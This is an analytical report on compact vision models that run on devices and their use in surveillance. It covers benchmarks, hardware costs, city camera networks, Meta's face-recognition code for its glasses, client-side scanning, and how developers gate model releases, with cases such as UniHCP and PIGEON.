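*RNNPool* (Saha, Kusupati and colleagues, 2020) summarises much larger blocks using two small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward. The first network reads along each row and each column of a patch. The second reads the row summaries forwards and backwards, then does the same for the column summaries, and its four results together describe the patch. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels placed every 8 pixels, a 640 × 640 picture becomes an 80 × 80 grid with 32 numbers at each point, or about 200 KB. The chip can process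 one patch at a time, so it never has to store the large maps.

A method developed by Saha and colleagues cut the peak working memory of MobileNetV2, a widely used compact model, from 2.29 MB to 0.24 MB without reducing its accuracy on a task with ten categories. They also built a face detector that needs only 225 KB of working memory. Face detection, the first step of face recognition, has therefore been possible on a microcontroller since 2020.

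A microcontroller still can't do much more than simple vision tasks well. Wilson distilled a general image model into a 378 KB version, which sorted small pictures into 100 categories with 62.7 per cent accuracy. When adapted to find objects in larger scenes, it scored only 7.7 out of 100. Even a version of the same network trained with labels scored 9.8.

### Speeds on real devices

Vision-language models, which answer typed questions about a picture, now also fit on phones. Tether AI Research's *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes two with about 460 million parameters each. At 4 bits per weight, each is roughly 230 MB instead of 1.8 GB. In the company's own tests, the faster model took 0.7 seconds on an iPhone 15 to describe a picture in one sentence, and 4.2 to 10.6 seconds on three Android phones. That is too slow for live video, but a phone could use the model to describe stored pictures.

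The table compares models that do different jobs, so it shows what each device can do, not which model is best.

| Model | Parameters | Task | Device | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PicoSAM2, 8-bit | 1.3 million | Outline one object | Sony IMX500 sensor | 14.3 ms | Bonazzi and colleagues |
| EdgeFace-XS | 1.77 million | Compute a face embedding | iPhone 15 Pro | 5.8 ms | Setyawan and colleagues |
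| FaceLiVTv2-S | 4.6 million | Compute a face embedding | iPhone 15 Pro | 0.5 ms | Setyawan and colleagues |
| ReLU-CLIP, 8-bit | 12.7 million | Compute an embedding to compare with phrases | Coral USB Edge TPU | 26.5 ms | jiaheguo521 |
| Meta's smallest encoder | 6 million | Compute general image embeddings | iPhone 15 Pro, main processor | 6.8 ms | Zhu and colleagues |
| Meta's 86-million encoder | 86 million | Compute general image embeddings | iPhone 15 Pro, main processor | 55.2 ms | Zhu and colleagues |
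| VisionPsy-Nano-Flash, 4-bit | 460 million | Describe a picture in a sentence | Galaxy S25 Ultra | 4.2 s | Tether AI Research |

The times for Meta's encoders are for pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. At 512 × 512, the larger encoder takes 305 milliseconds. The smaller one is much faster but less accurate. In a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, it scored 66.3 per cent, while the larger one scored 84.1 per cent and their teacher model 87.0 per cent.

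### What the hardware costs

A camera that can run such models costs less than many phones. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, lists a camera with the IMX500 sensor at $70. It comes with an object-detection model already loaded, according to eeNews Europe, but needs a computer to control it. *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5* (Upton, 2026) lists the company's Raspberry Pi 4 with 2 GB of memory at $67.50 from 1 October 2026, and the newer Raspberry Pi 5 at $77.50. The camera and the Raspberry Pi 4 together cost $137.50, before a case and power supply.

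Computers with more memory have become much more expensive. The price of a 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5 rose by $80 to $385 on 2 November (Upton, 2026, *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*). That is more than three times its launch price, and *Why the Raspberry Pi 5 now costs three times its launch price* (James, 2026) attributes the increase to the AI industry's demand for memory. The 16 GB board now costs about five times as much as the 2 GB one. Higher memory prices therefore give anyone who wants many cameras a stronger reason to use compact models.

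### What small models lose

Compact models look almost perfect on the best-known test of face recognition, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). *EdgeFace-XXS* (George, Ecabert and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 99.73 per cent for its EdgeFace-XS model, which has 1.77 million parameters. The model has to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the test has 6,000 such pairs, half of which do. Most of the photographs are news pictures of public figures.

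A score like this is little help in predicting how a model would perform on a street camera, partly because the test is too small. LFW has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so it can't measure a false match rate below one in 3,000. London's police operate at roughly one in 5 billion. If EdgeFace's errors on LFW were evenly split between false matches and misses, its false match rate would be about 0.27 per cent. At that rate, a passer-by would falsely match about 49 of the 18,000 faces on London's list. An operator would set a much stricter threshold and miss more of the people on the list, but the LFW score doesn't show how many more. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) treats tests like LFW as uninformative and measures errors on its own data.

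The photographs in LFW are also so easy that good and mediocre models get similar scores. EdgeFace-XS scores only 0.14 points below a model with 119 million parameters in the comparison by Setyawan and colleagues. On a test that pairs front views with profiles, EdgeFace-XS scores 94.37 per cent and the large model 99.45, so the small model makes about ten times as many errors.

Small and blurred faces are harder still. The larger FaceLiVTv2 models score about 99.8 per cent on LFW, but on TinyFace, a collection of low-resolution faces, they rank the right person first in only about half of searches, even after extra training on such pictures. A larger model that needs about 40 times as many operations scores 61 per cent, and the best in the comparison, trained specifically to handle low resolution, scores 70 per cent. Accuracy is lower partly because the pictures no longer contain enough detail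 to tell some people apart.

Face-recognition models usually take a crop of about 112 × 112 pixels, but compact systems can leave faces much smaller than that by shrinking the picture to save time. Sony gives the camera's resolution as 2,028 × 1,520 pixels at 40 frames a second. If a program shrinks such a frame to 512 pixels wide before looking for faces, a face 60 pixels wide shrinks to 15 pixels, and the detector may miss it. Processing the frame at full size avoids this but takes much longer.

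Images taken in the dark are noisier, and longer exposures blur moving people. Setyawan and colleagues say that compact convolutional models have trouble with poor lighting, hidden faces and extreme angles, but none of their eight experiments tests dark scenes separately.

Searching a long watchlist accurately is hard even with good pictures. On IJB-C, a harder test than LFW, EdgeFace-XS recognises 94.85 per cent of matching faces at a false match rate of one in 10,000. With London's watchlist, that rate would produce nearly two false matches per passer-by. London's actual rate is about 500,000 times lower, and at that rate EdgeFace-XS would miss more than the roughly 5 per cent of matching faces it misses on IJB-C.

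*Sustainable Face Recognition on Low-Power Devices with VQ-VAE Embeddings* (Chronis, Papadopoulos and Varlamis, 2026) also notes that compact face models are usually less accurate than full-size ones. It proposes running only part of the system on the device. The camera finds a face and compresses it into a short code, and a server rebuilds the picture and runs a large recognition model on it. This keeps the camera cheap but requires a network connection.

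An operator can also make up for a weak model by placing cameras better. At a turnstile or a shop door, people pass close to the camera, one at a time and in good light, and the program can combine several frames of each face. The weaknesses of compact models therefore protect people crossing a large square more than they protect people who have to pass through a gate.

### The same methods in other products

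These methods, such as rounding weights to 8 bits, work the same way whether the model finds weeds in a field or pedestrians in a street. Wilson suggests wildlife monitoring and industrial inspection as uses for microcontroller models, and Bonazzi and colleagues mention smart glasses. A sensor in a forest and a hidden camera in a city both need a model that runs for a long time on a small battery without a network connection, so research that improves one also improves the other.

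Sometimes systems with different purposes can even use the same weights. The ReLU-CLIP model compares a picture with a list of phrases, and the user can change the phrases without retraining the model. A farmer could enter "a cow lying down", and a police force could enter "a person carrying a placard". The only difference between the two systems would be a file of a few kilobytes, which either user could make on a laptop. The published accuracy figures don't show how well the model would do at either job.

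Face-recognition models are easier to identify, because their developers train them to tell people apart. Setyawan and colleagues used about 17 million pictures of 360,232 people. A developer could reasonably treat such a model as more sensitive than a weed detector. But the face-recognition model is still dual-use, since the same weights could be used to unlock a phone or search a crowd.

General encoders like Meta's are harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues released theirs publicly, and in some tests they kept the encoder fixed and trained only one small layer on top of it. Someone else could use the same approach to train a layer to recognise crop diseases or police uniforms.

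## What changes when the analysis runs on the device

The operator of a camera network can send all the video to a server for analysis, or analyse it in the cameras and send only the results. Analysis in the cameras needs far less network capacity and can work without a connection. It does little to reduce the cost of installing the cameras, compiling a list of people to look for, or paying officers to respond to alerts.

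### The cost of a thousand cameras

Suppose a camera produces 4 megabits of video a second and 10,000 people walk past it each day. A day of video takes 4 × 86,400 / 8 = 43,200 MB, or about 43 GB. If a model in the camera instead computes one 8,192-byte embedding per person, the size used in Meta's app, the day's embeddings take about 82 MB, roughly 530 times less. The table scales this to 1,000 cameras. Its middle row assumes the operator also wants a 20 KB picture of each face.

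| What the cameras send | Average traffic | Data per day | Storage for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All video | 4 Gbit/s | 43.2 TB | 1.3 PB (1,300 TB) |
| Embeddings and small pictures | 26 Mbit/s | 282 GB | 8.5 TB |
| Embeddings only | 7.6 Mbit/s | 82 GB | 2.5 TB |

A good home internet connection could carry the embeddings from all 1,000 cameras, and one hard drive could hold a month of them. The difference in data size between video and embeddings may be smaller in practice, because a camera can heavily compress video of an empty street, and a program that computes several embeddings per person sends more data.

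Only the saving in network traffic depends on where the model runs. A server can also turn video into embeddings and delete the video, which leaves just as little to store. An operator who wants the footage as evidence has to store it somewhere, even if the cameras do the analysis.

On-device analysis also avoids the delay of sending data to a server and back, which is usually a fraction of a second. Avoiding that delay helps glasses warn a blind pedestrian about a cyclist in time, but it makes little difference to a police officer who needs a minute to reach someone in a crowd.

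Recognising a face requires the watchlist as well as the model. At 8,192 bytes per face, London's list of about 18,000 faces would take 147 MB, which fits on a phone but exceeds the 8 MB limit of Sony's image sensor. A small camera would probably send each embedding to a server that holds the list. More powerful cameras could store the list themselves, but the operator would have to keep 1,000 copies up to date, and anyone who stole a camera might get the list too.

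Power matters mainly for cameras that run on batteries. At the efficiency given earlier for Sony's sensor, 1,000 sensors at full speed would use about 250 watts to run their models, which is trivial for a city. But a battery-powered camera has to keep its radio on if it transmits video all day. If it sends 8 KB at a time instead, it can switch the radio off between sightings.

A camera that runs its own model doesn't even need a network. At 82 MB a day, a 64 GB memory card would hold more than two years of embeddings, and the operator could collect the card by hand. Such a camera could record people on a remote footpath or in a village with no mobile signal, though while offline it can't alert anyone in time to stop the people it records.

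The largest saving in staff comes from automation, whether the model runs on a server or in the camera. If one person can watch 20 screens, 1,000 cameras without automation need 50 people at any moment, and perhaps 250 on the payroll to cover nights, weekends and holidays.

Alerts also create new work for officers, and moving the model from a server to a camera wouldn't reduce it. London's police received about one alert for every 1,600 faces scanned in 2026. At that rate, 1,000 cameras that each scan 10,000 faces a day would produce about 6,200 alerts. If each alert took an officer 15 minutes, responding to them all would fill more than 190 eight-hour shifts. The real number of shifts would probably be lower, since one wanted person may pass several cameras and need stopping only once.

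On-device analysis is also harder for outsiders to notice. A central system needs a large data connection and often a contract with a cloud company. Journalists can investigate that company, and a court can order it to hand over records. A camera that starts recognising faces after a software update looks the same from the street as one that only counts people.

### City networks

Project NOLA, a private non-profit, runs one of the largest face-recognition networks in the United States, in New Orleans. According to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (2026), a former police officer founded the organisation, which had about 1,500 cameras in 2015 and more than 5,000 by 2025. It added face recognition in 2022. Residents and campaigners map the cameras because neither the city nor the police put them up.

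Project NOLA keeps its costs down by having home and business owners host its cameras and pay a monthly "cloud fee" that starts at $20. The fee suggests that video is stored centrally, and the founder has long been able to watch live feeds on his own screen, so video clearly leaves the cameras. But this doesn't show where the software compares faces, so the network isn't evidence of what on-device models can do.

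Hong Kong's network is larger and belongs to the state. Police activated face recognition on it on 16 November 2026, according to an AFP report in Blick, *À Hong Kong, l'IA scrute les visages dans l'espace public* (2026). The programme, SmartView, had about 11,000 cameras at the end of 2025. Police had installed 5,000 of them and other departments 6,000, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026). The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) reports a plan to add 20,000 a year and reach about 60,000 by 2028. That total will include other bodies' cameras, and the police also intend to connect shopping malls.

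The system depends heavily on central computers. In RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025), a senior superintendent said that many new cameras already had face-recognition functions, but that the police could activate them only "when our backend is ready". The video also goes to police headquarters. *District governance* (2025), an article from the government's news service, describes officers there watching a typhoon through the cameras and sharing the feeds with the drainage department.

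Central computing power limits what Hong Kong police can do with the SmartView cameras. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports, quotes a police superintendent as saying that limited computing resources rule out face recognition on every camera. Officers can direct those resources to particular cameras for round-the-clock analysis. They can also search recorded video for a suspect or set an alert for a missing person.

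The police told a Chinese state-run newspaper that they keep footage for at most 31 days and face-recognition data for at most 180 days (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). The longer limit is practical because embeddings take up much less storage than video. At the rates assumed above, 60,000 cameras would produce about 80 PB of video in 31 days and less than 1 PB of embeddings in 180 days.

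The longer limit also makes it possible to search for a person's past appearances. The Hong Kong news site HK01, cited in the same digest, reports that police can find out when and where a person appeared even after the footage is gone. If so, the system must have stored data about people's faces before anyone was looking for them. Press reports disagree on whether this data includes pictures of faces or only records such as times and places.

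Hong Kong's police describe several safeguards. According to Zhao, only a small number of trained officers may use face recognition, a supervisor must approve each use, and the system logs every operation. Officers must also review whatever the software flags. These rules limit how the police use the network, but the police wrote them and could change them without replacing any cameras.

Some products run the whole analysis on site. Jadhav (2026), in *Vsblty brings facial recognition to four-camera edge AI platform*, describes a four-camera system that offers face recognition and number-plate detection without cloud processing. A network of 1,000 cameras would need 250 of these systems, while a shop or a block of flats needs only one. Such products therefore help a small operator, who would otherwise have to rent a server, more than they help a city that already has a control room.

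### Whether the model is the scarce input

In Hong Kong, the model doesn't seem to have been what delayed police use of face recognition. In July 2025 the police had cameras with the function built in and hoped to use it by the end of the year. They activated it 16 months later, having attributed the wait to the backend. Legal and political caution may also have contributed to the delay.

The cameras are a much larger expense. HKFP's *Hong Kong police may add facial recognition to CCTV cameras this year* puts the cost of the expansion at HK$4 billion, an average of about HK$80,000 (US$10,000) for each of the roughly 50,000 cameras still to be added. This average is crude because some of those cameras already exist and only need connecting. Still, it is more than 70 times the combined price of a Raspberry Pi computer and an AI camera, US$137.50, so most of the money must be going to something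 other than a chip that can run a compact model.

The police credit the network with helping to solve 2,192 criminal cases and arrest 2,831 people by 31 October 2026, about two weeks before face recognition was activated. These are the force's own figures, and it might have solved some of the cases without the network. But they suggest that much of the network's value comes from having cameras in the right places and officers to search the footage.

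A state also already has an identity database. Police hold photographs of people they have arrested, and governments hold passport and identity-card pictures. A private operator can film strangers and recognise them when they return, but needs labelled photographs to learn their names.

A better compact model could matter even to Hong Kong in one respect. The police say they lack the computing power to run face recognition on every camera. If each camera computed its own embeddings accurately, that constraint would largely disappear, and the police could run face recognition on all cameras instead of selected ones. The effect on the public could be large even though the model is a small part of the budget. However, many of Hong Kong's cameras already come with face-recognition software, so the police would probably turn to their suppliers before applying to a university research group.

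A small operator who wants to find one person needs no staff, only a few cheap cameras and one photograph to serve as the identity database. These cost almost nothing, so a good model is a larger share of what the operator still lacks than it would be for a large operator.

### Meta's glasses

Whoever controls the software on personal devices does not have to pay for the cameras. Customers buy smart glasses, charge them and carry them into places where no city could install a camera. A company can then add a new function to every pair with an update.

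Meta came close to doing this, despite earlier trouble over face recognition. In 2020 it settled an Illinois class action over biometric data for $650 million. The next year it shut down face recognition on Facebook and promised to delete more than a billion faceprints (users' face embeddings). In 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over claims that it had collected biometric data unlawfully. But by January 2026, as WIRED later found, Meta had begun building the core of NameTag into the Meta AI app, which its smart glasses need for key features. The app had more than 50 million downloads, though this figure doesn't measure the number of working cameras, since many people who have the app may not own the glasses.

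In February, before the public knew about the code, the New York Times published internal documents in which Meta considered launching the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when its critics would be busy with other things. The same day, EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, asked federal and state regulators to block the feature. In April Meta said it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before any launch. A May version of the app gave the feature a friendlier name, "Connections", and invited users to "remember the people you met".

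WIRED published its analysis of the code on Thursday 4 June. EFF published its own confirmation the same day in *Move Fast, Surveil Things* (Quintin, 2026). On Friday Meta released a version of the app without the face-recognition software, the alert for a recognised person or the folder for unrecognised faces. WIRED found only fragments left, including a menu label and a link that no longer worked.

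Meta says there was no product. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said the company couldn't explain how the feature would work because "the feature does not exist", and later called it "purely exploratory". Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". Another spokesperson said on 5 June that nothing had shipped to consumers and that Meta was not "building a central face database", according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*. The company didn't explain why it removed the code or say whether it had planned to before the story appeared.

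NameTag's models were on customers' phones, so the statement that nothing had shipped is true only if it means a working feature. No customer could use NameTag, and companies often ship unfinished features switched off. The denial of a central database doesn't address the main worry, because the system could identify strangers without any central search. The app was designed to compare faces with a database on each phone, which Meta could update remotely.

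Critics worried about who would wear the glasses. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026) cites reports of US border agents wearing Meta glasses during operations inside the country. The letter warns that immigration officers could use face recognition to target immigrants and identify peaceful protesters. Privacy groups also feared that stalkers would use it. Quintin told WIRED that Meta seemed to have created a way to turn its customers into "a distributed surveillance machine".

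A tool like this could also help people who are blind, or who have trouble remembering faces, by telling them which of their friends has just walked in. Meta wouldn't tell WIRED whether it was building NameTag for blind users. A version limited to acquaintances who had agreed to be recognised would help these users without identifying strangers, provided it did not keep the faces it failed to recognise.

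The dispute continued after the removal. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said the episode showed why privacy laws need strong enforcement, as The Next Web reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. In September, two parents and their children filed a proposed class action accusing Meta of collecting children's photographs from Facebook and Instagram for the system. Meta calls the suit "without merit", according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*.

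On-device software can be easier to inspect than a server. If the glasses had sent pictures to Meta for recognition, outsiders would have had much less to examine. Outsiders can inspect a consumer app this way, but hardly a sealed police camera on a lamp post.

The model wasn't scarce here either, because Meta had built one and could deliver it to millions of phones at little cost. The feature still needed a database of faces and names, and Meta still had to decide to switch it on.

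### Scanning private pictures on phones

Client-side scanning is software that checks a phone's contents on the phone itself and reports what it finds to someone else. Its main proposed use is to detect pictures of child sexual abuse. Many messaging services now use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company can't check pictures on its servers. A program on the phone can check them before encryption.

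Apple announced the best-known plan in August 2021. A neural network on the phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photograph before uploading it to iCloud. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. The phone would compare the hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images supplied by child-protection organisations. Apple could examine the matching pictures only after an account had about 30 of them. Apple paused the plan within weeks after strong criticism and abandoned it in December 2022.

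In *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), fourteen security researchers argue against client-side scanning, mainly because it puts a search tool on everyone's device without any suspicion of the owner. A phone tap normally needs a target, while a scanner checks everybody to find a few offenders. This would be mass surveillance in the sense used here, even if almost nobody's pictures were reported.

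They also argue that nothing in the technology restricts scanning to images of child abuse. A phone stores only a list of codes, and its owner can't tell whether a code stands for an abuse image or a protest poster. A government could order a company to add to the list. If the software scans only pictures being uploaded, an update could extend scanning to everything on the phone. Scanning might catch fewer offenders than its supporters hope, because people can alter pictures until they no longer match, or use another app. Attackers could also make harmless pictures that match and send them to someone they want to get into trouble.

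Supporters of client-side scanning start from the harm to children. Abuse images circulate for years after the crime, and victims know that strangers are still looking at them. Reports from technology companies help the police find offenders and sometimes rescue a child from continuing abuse. If companies encrypt messages and do nothing else, many of those reports will stop. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials at Britain's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agencies, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that client-side scanning could be made safe in many situations. They suggested, among other things, that several child-protection groups jointly vouch for the list of images to scan for, so that no single government could secretly add to it.

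That would answer part of the objection, because a list that organisations in different countries have to approve is much harder to abuse than one a single company controls. But it works only for known pictures. To find new abuse images, a phone needs a classifier, a model that predicts what a picture shows, and nobody can audit a classifier by checking a list. Errors are also a bigger problem with classifiers. If one wrongly flagged one picture in 10,000 and people sent a billion pictures a day, it would produce 100,000 false reports daily, many of them about families' pictures of their own children.

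The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 covered both kinds. It would have allowed authorities to order companies to detect known images, new images and attempts by adults to groom children. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 limited such orders to suspects and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory detection from its position and proposed making permanent a temporary exemption that let companies scan voluntarily. Parliament and the Council took these positions into negotiations on a final text. Some critics fear that the Council's version could still push companies towards scanning, because it requires them to reduce risks on their services.

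Britain already has a legal power of this kind. The Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. The government told Parliament in September 2023 that Ofcom could require this only where it was technically feasible. In December 2025 the government said it wanted to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images, and encouraged phone makers to build in software that detects nudity.

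A nudity filter and a scanner can use similar models, but a scanner that reports matches gives a company or government new information, while a filter that blurs a picture on a child's phone and informs nobody does not. In both cases, whoever controls the phone's operating system decides what to install, and a research group's refusal to publish its weights would make little difference to Apple or Google.

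### When local processing protects people

The privacy argument for running models on the device is strong. If pictures never leave the device, a company can't train other models on them, its employees can't look through them, and a hacker who breaks into its servers won't find them. Police can't obtain years of footage from a cloud company that never received it. For the 1,000 cameras in the example, local analysis could keep 1.3 PB of video a month out of a central archive, where an operator could later search it for purposes nobody had thought of when it was recorded.

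In October 2026, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry into claims that Meta trains its AI models on sensitive images from its glasses, including images of people who never agreed to it (Law360, *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). The senators called the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (quoted in Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Glasses that processed every picture locally and then deleted it would remove the risk of images being used for training, for both wearers and bystanders.

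Some on-device products protect the privacy of everyone in view. A sensor that counts people in a station and sends only the total gives the operator a useful figure and reveals almost nothing about any individual. A fall detector in an elderly person's bedroom can call for help without sending anyone a video of the room. If these products needed a server to analyze the video, their owners would have to stream it to a company. Withholding compact models could therefore push developers back to the cloud and make some uses less private.

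Keeping data on a device protects the people filmed only if the device's owner can't use that data against them. A stalker's smart glasses could recognise a woman in the street entirely offline, and the stalker would find her even though no pictures left the device. Using face recognition to unlock a phone is different because the person whose face is analysed normally controls the device.

Protecting bystanders depends first on what leaves the device. An operator who says "no images leave the camera" may still be tracking people by their embeddings. The device also has to delete strangers' pictures and embeddings immediately, rather than keep them in case they prove useful later. NameTag would not have met this requirement, because it was designed to store unrecognised faces on the phone.

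These limits also have to remain in place after software updates. If the maker or the owner can remotely switch on storage or add a watchlist, bystanders have to rely on their promise not to. Outsiders would need a way to check which software a device runs, and the people filmed would need a way to find out that the device is there and to object.

That last condition is hard to meet with glasses. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 potential bystanders in China. Bystanders wanted more control over the sharing of their data, and more say beforehand, than wearers were willing to give. In sensitive settings, 65 to 90 per cent of bystanders said they would take some defensive action. People may not do in the street what they say in a survey, but the disagreement suggests that manufacturers can't leave the matter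 to wearers' courtesy.

Wang and colleagues also had 20 researchers and experienced users assess twelve ways of protecting bystanders, and each method had a drawback. A small recording light is easy to miss in daylight, while a more obvious signal disrupts conversation. Bystanders could wear a marker to show they don't want to be filmed, but this puts the work on them and fails if a manufacturer ignores the marker. Automatic blurring can work without any action by bystanders, but they can't tell whether it is switched on.

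## How gated release works and whom it screens

A developer who gates a model has to decide what to hold back, who may apply, what evidence to ask for, who judges the applications and what successful applicants must sign. They also have to decide what, if anything, to do once the files are on someone else's computer.

### The parts of a gate

Developers who gate a model usually withhold the weights, which are harder to replace than the code. They can also withhold the training data or a single component, such as the part that tells people apart.

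It is easier to ask applicants who they are than to find out what they intend to do. *Instruct-ReID* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) includes the full access agreement for a benchmark that combines 12 public person re-identification datasets. Applicants give their name, organisation, position, e-mail address, postal address and signature, but the form has no space for their planned use. They agree to use the material only for non-commercial research, to avoid "unlawful, unethical, or malicious purposes" and not to pass it on. The researchers' institute may end anyone's access at any time, but this only prevents further downloads.

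### Forms, filters and reviews

Many developers restrict access to their models through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes two settings. With automatic approval, users get access as soon as they accept the conditions. With manual approval, requests wait until the model's owner accepts or rejects them. A rejected user can't apply again, and the owner can withdraw access from an accepted user.

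Users may not be able to tell from the form whether approval is automatic. Zhou, in *Model Card for RETFound_DINOv3*, offers a medical model to anyone who logs in, shares contact details and accepts the conditions. If approval is automatic, everyone who completes these steps gets the model. The owner gets a list of names, which may deter people who want to stay anonymous, but nobody has judged whether the people on the list should have the model.

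Manual approval doesn't guarantee that a person reads each application. Owners can also process requests through an API, so a script could reject people because of their country or an empty field. In *Request for Reconsideration of VGGT-Omega Access for Academic Research*, Pearl-Ding, a student in China, reported an automatic rejection, with no specific reason, from a gated Meta model that reconstructs scenes in 3D. Another applicant failed to get Meta's language model Llama 3.3 through Hugging Face but got it through Meta's own site. A reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* attributes such decisions to Meta employees but gives no source.

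Meta also gates SAM 3.1, an updated version of its SAM 3 model for outlining objects. On the model's Hugging Face page, at least six people have asked Meta to reconsider a refusal. VSVedeneev wanted to outline the spokes of alloy wheels in product photographs (*Request to Reconsider Rejected Access for Automotive Wheel Segmentation Research*). CUDDLIU, an engineer at a Shanghai robotics company, wanted robots to recognise stairs and obstacles (*Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*). hallowheart planned research on robotic manipulation at the Harbin Institute of Technology (*Request for reconsideration of gated model access*). liangzi001, a developer in China who makes 3D characters and props, said Meta had given no reason for the refusal (*Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*). Issea-Occupia, an undergraduate at Xidian University, and landrock0720,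 who was labelling pictures of industrial materials, posted similar requests under similar titles. A seventh applicant, chris16482, who runs an Australian 3D-scanning company, was still waiting for an answer (*Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*).

These posts show that Meta refuses some applicants, but not how often, because people it accepts have no reason to complain. They also don't show why it refuses people. Four of the six refused applicants named a Chinese employer, university or address. Export rules might explain some of these cases, because the US government has restricted exports to the Harbin Institute of Technology since 2020. The pattern might also just reflect who applies. If the applicants described their work honestly, Meta refused people who had no interest in surveillance.

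Three of the six promised not to use SAM 3.1 for surveillance. Someone who did want it for surveillance could make the same promise.

Meta uses a similar gate for DINOv3, its family of general image encoders. Applicants give their contact details and date of birth, then wait for approval. One user on Hugging Face complained of being rejected "for no reason" and offered other users a copy from elsewhere.

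### UniHCP: leaving out one component

Ci, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to release a model without its most sensitive function. *UniHCP* describes a single model that detects pedestrians in images, locates their joints, outlines parts of their bodies and clothing, lists their visible attributes and re-identifies them across cameras. Training it on 2.3 million samples from 33 public datasets took 120 hours on 88 graphics processors. Such a model could be used in a street-camera network, but one of the grants that funded the paper was for a visual prosthesis for blind people.

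In an appendix on ethics, Ci and colleagues recognised that misuse could reveal people's identities without their consent. They promised to release the pretrained model only case by case, to people who sign an agreement limiting it to research, and to leave out the "query tokens" for person re-identification.

Query tokens are short lists of numbers that select a task. The shared network turns a picture into general features, and the queries pick out those needed for a task such as finding body joints. All five tasks share 99.97 per cent of the model's 109.1 million parameters. Re-identification uses six queries of 256 numbers each, plus a second set for people who have changed clothes. The withheld component, including position codes, is only about 6,000 numbers.

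Without those numbers, the released file can't re-identify anyone immediately. But the shared network has already learned from about 268,000 pictures labelled by identity, and a recipient could train new queries on a public dataset. Ci and colleagues showed that little training can be enough for another task. They trained only the queries and position codes on a single labelled picture, and the model correctly located 83.8 per cent of joints in a new dataset, compared with 93.2 per cent when they trained the whole model on the full dataset.

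The developers didn't run the single-picture test for re-identification, which they consider very different from the other tasks, but they did train the whole model further on individual re-identification datasets. This step, which they call "quick finetuning", raised its score on Market-1501, a standard test, from 80.7 to 90.3 per cent. The original queries were in place when this training began, so the result doesn't directly measure what a recipient without them could achieve. Still, leaving out the queries would probably delay a skilled user by days or weeks, while someone who can only run finished software might give up. Against skilled users, the safeguard depends mainly on which recipients the developers choose.

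The gate was still in place three years later, in May 2026. OpenGVLab's *UniHCP* page offered the code, including the script for the full training run, but not the weights. To get a download link for those, applicants had to e-mail a signed agreement. The page listed no other conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether "case by case" means a careful review or a check that the form is complete.

The agreement also binds only outside applicants. Three of UniHCP's ten authors worked at SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company. In 2019 the US government restricted exports to SenseTime over its alleged role in surveillance and repression in Xinjiang, which the company denies. The paper contains no evidence that SenseTime used UniHCP in a product, but the agreement would not have prevented the company from doing so.

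Seven of the ten also worked on Instruct-ReID, a model that searches for a person using a picture and an instruction such as "Ignore clothes". The paper by He and colleagues lists the model and its code as available, and its printed agreement covers the benchmark, not the model. Mostly the same researchers thus treated re-identification as the part of one model to hold back, and later announced a dedicated re-identification model without describing any gate for it.

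### PIGEON: judging the purpose

PIGEON estimates where someone took a photograph. It could help a stalker work out where a victim lives from pictures posted online, though it is neither a compact model nor a tool for recognising people. In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) tested it on 5,000 places from Google Street View. It placed 40.4 per cent within 25 km of the right location and 5.4 per cent within 1 km. It also won all six games against a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, an online location-guessing game. A second version works on single photographs of any kind.

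Haas and colleagues argue that working out where an image was taken has good uses, such as navigation and investigative journalism, but poses privacy risks. They were also concerned about military use. To their knowledge, theirs was the first leading paper in the field in five years without military funding. They withheld the weights and released the code only for academic validation. They acknowledge that such models can't yet reliably find the right street, so their concern was partly about more precise models in the future.

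In April 2025, Haas and colleagues' code page still offered no weights. They had also withheld the datasets and the map of regions that the model chooses between, so anyone who wants a working model from the published code has to collect new pictures and retrain it. They have kept to this policy even as other tools for locating photographs have appeared.

The project's page, *PIGEON* (2024), invites institutions to apply if their use is "socially beneficial". Three of the researchers take the requests and decide for themselves what qualifies. As an example, they say they have worked with INTERPOL, the international police organisation, on a criminal investigation.

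PIGEON's test of social benefit admitted a live police investigation that UniHCP's research-only rule would have excluded. PIGEON's criterion is better, since it depends on what the applicant will do, but it is also much harder for the developers to apply. INTERPOL connects the police forces of most of the world's countries, and some governments have misused its wanted-person notices to pursue dissidents abroad. Helping with one investigation may be clearly worthwhile even if giving the same organisation a permanent copy of the model would not be.

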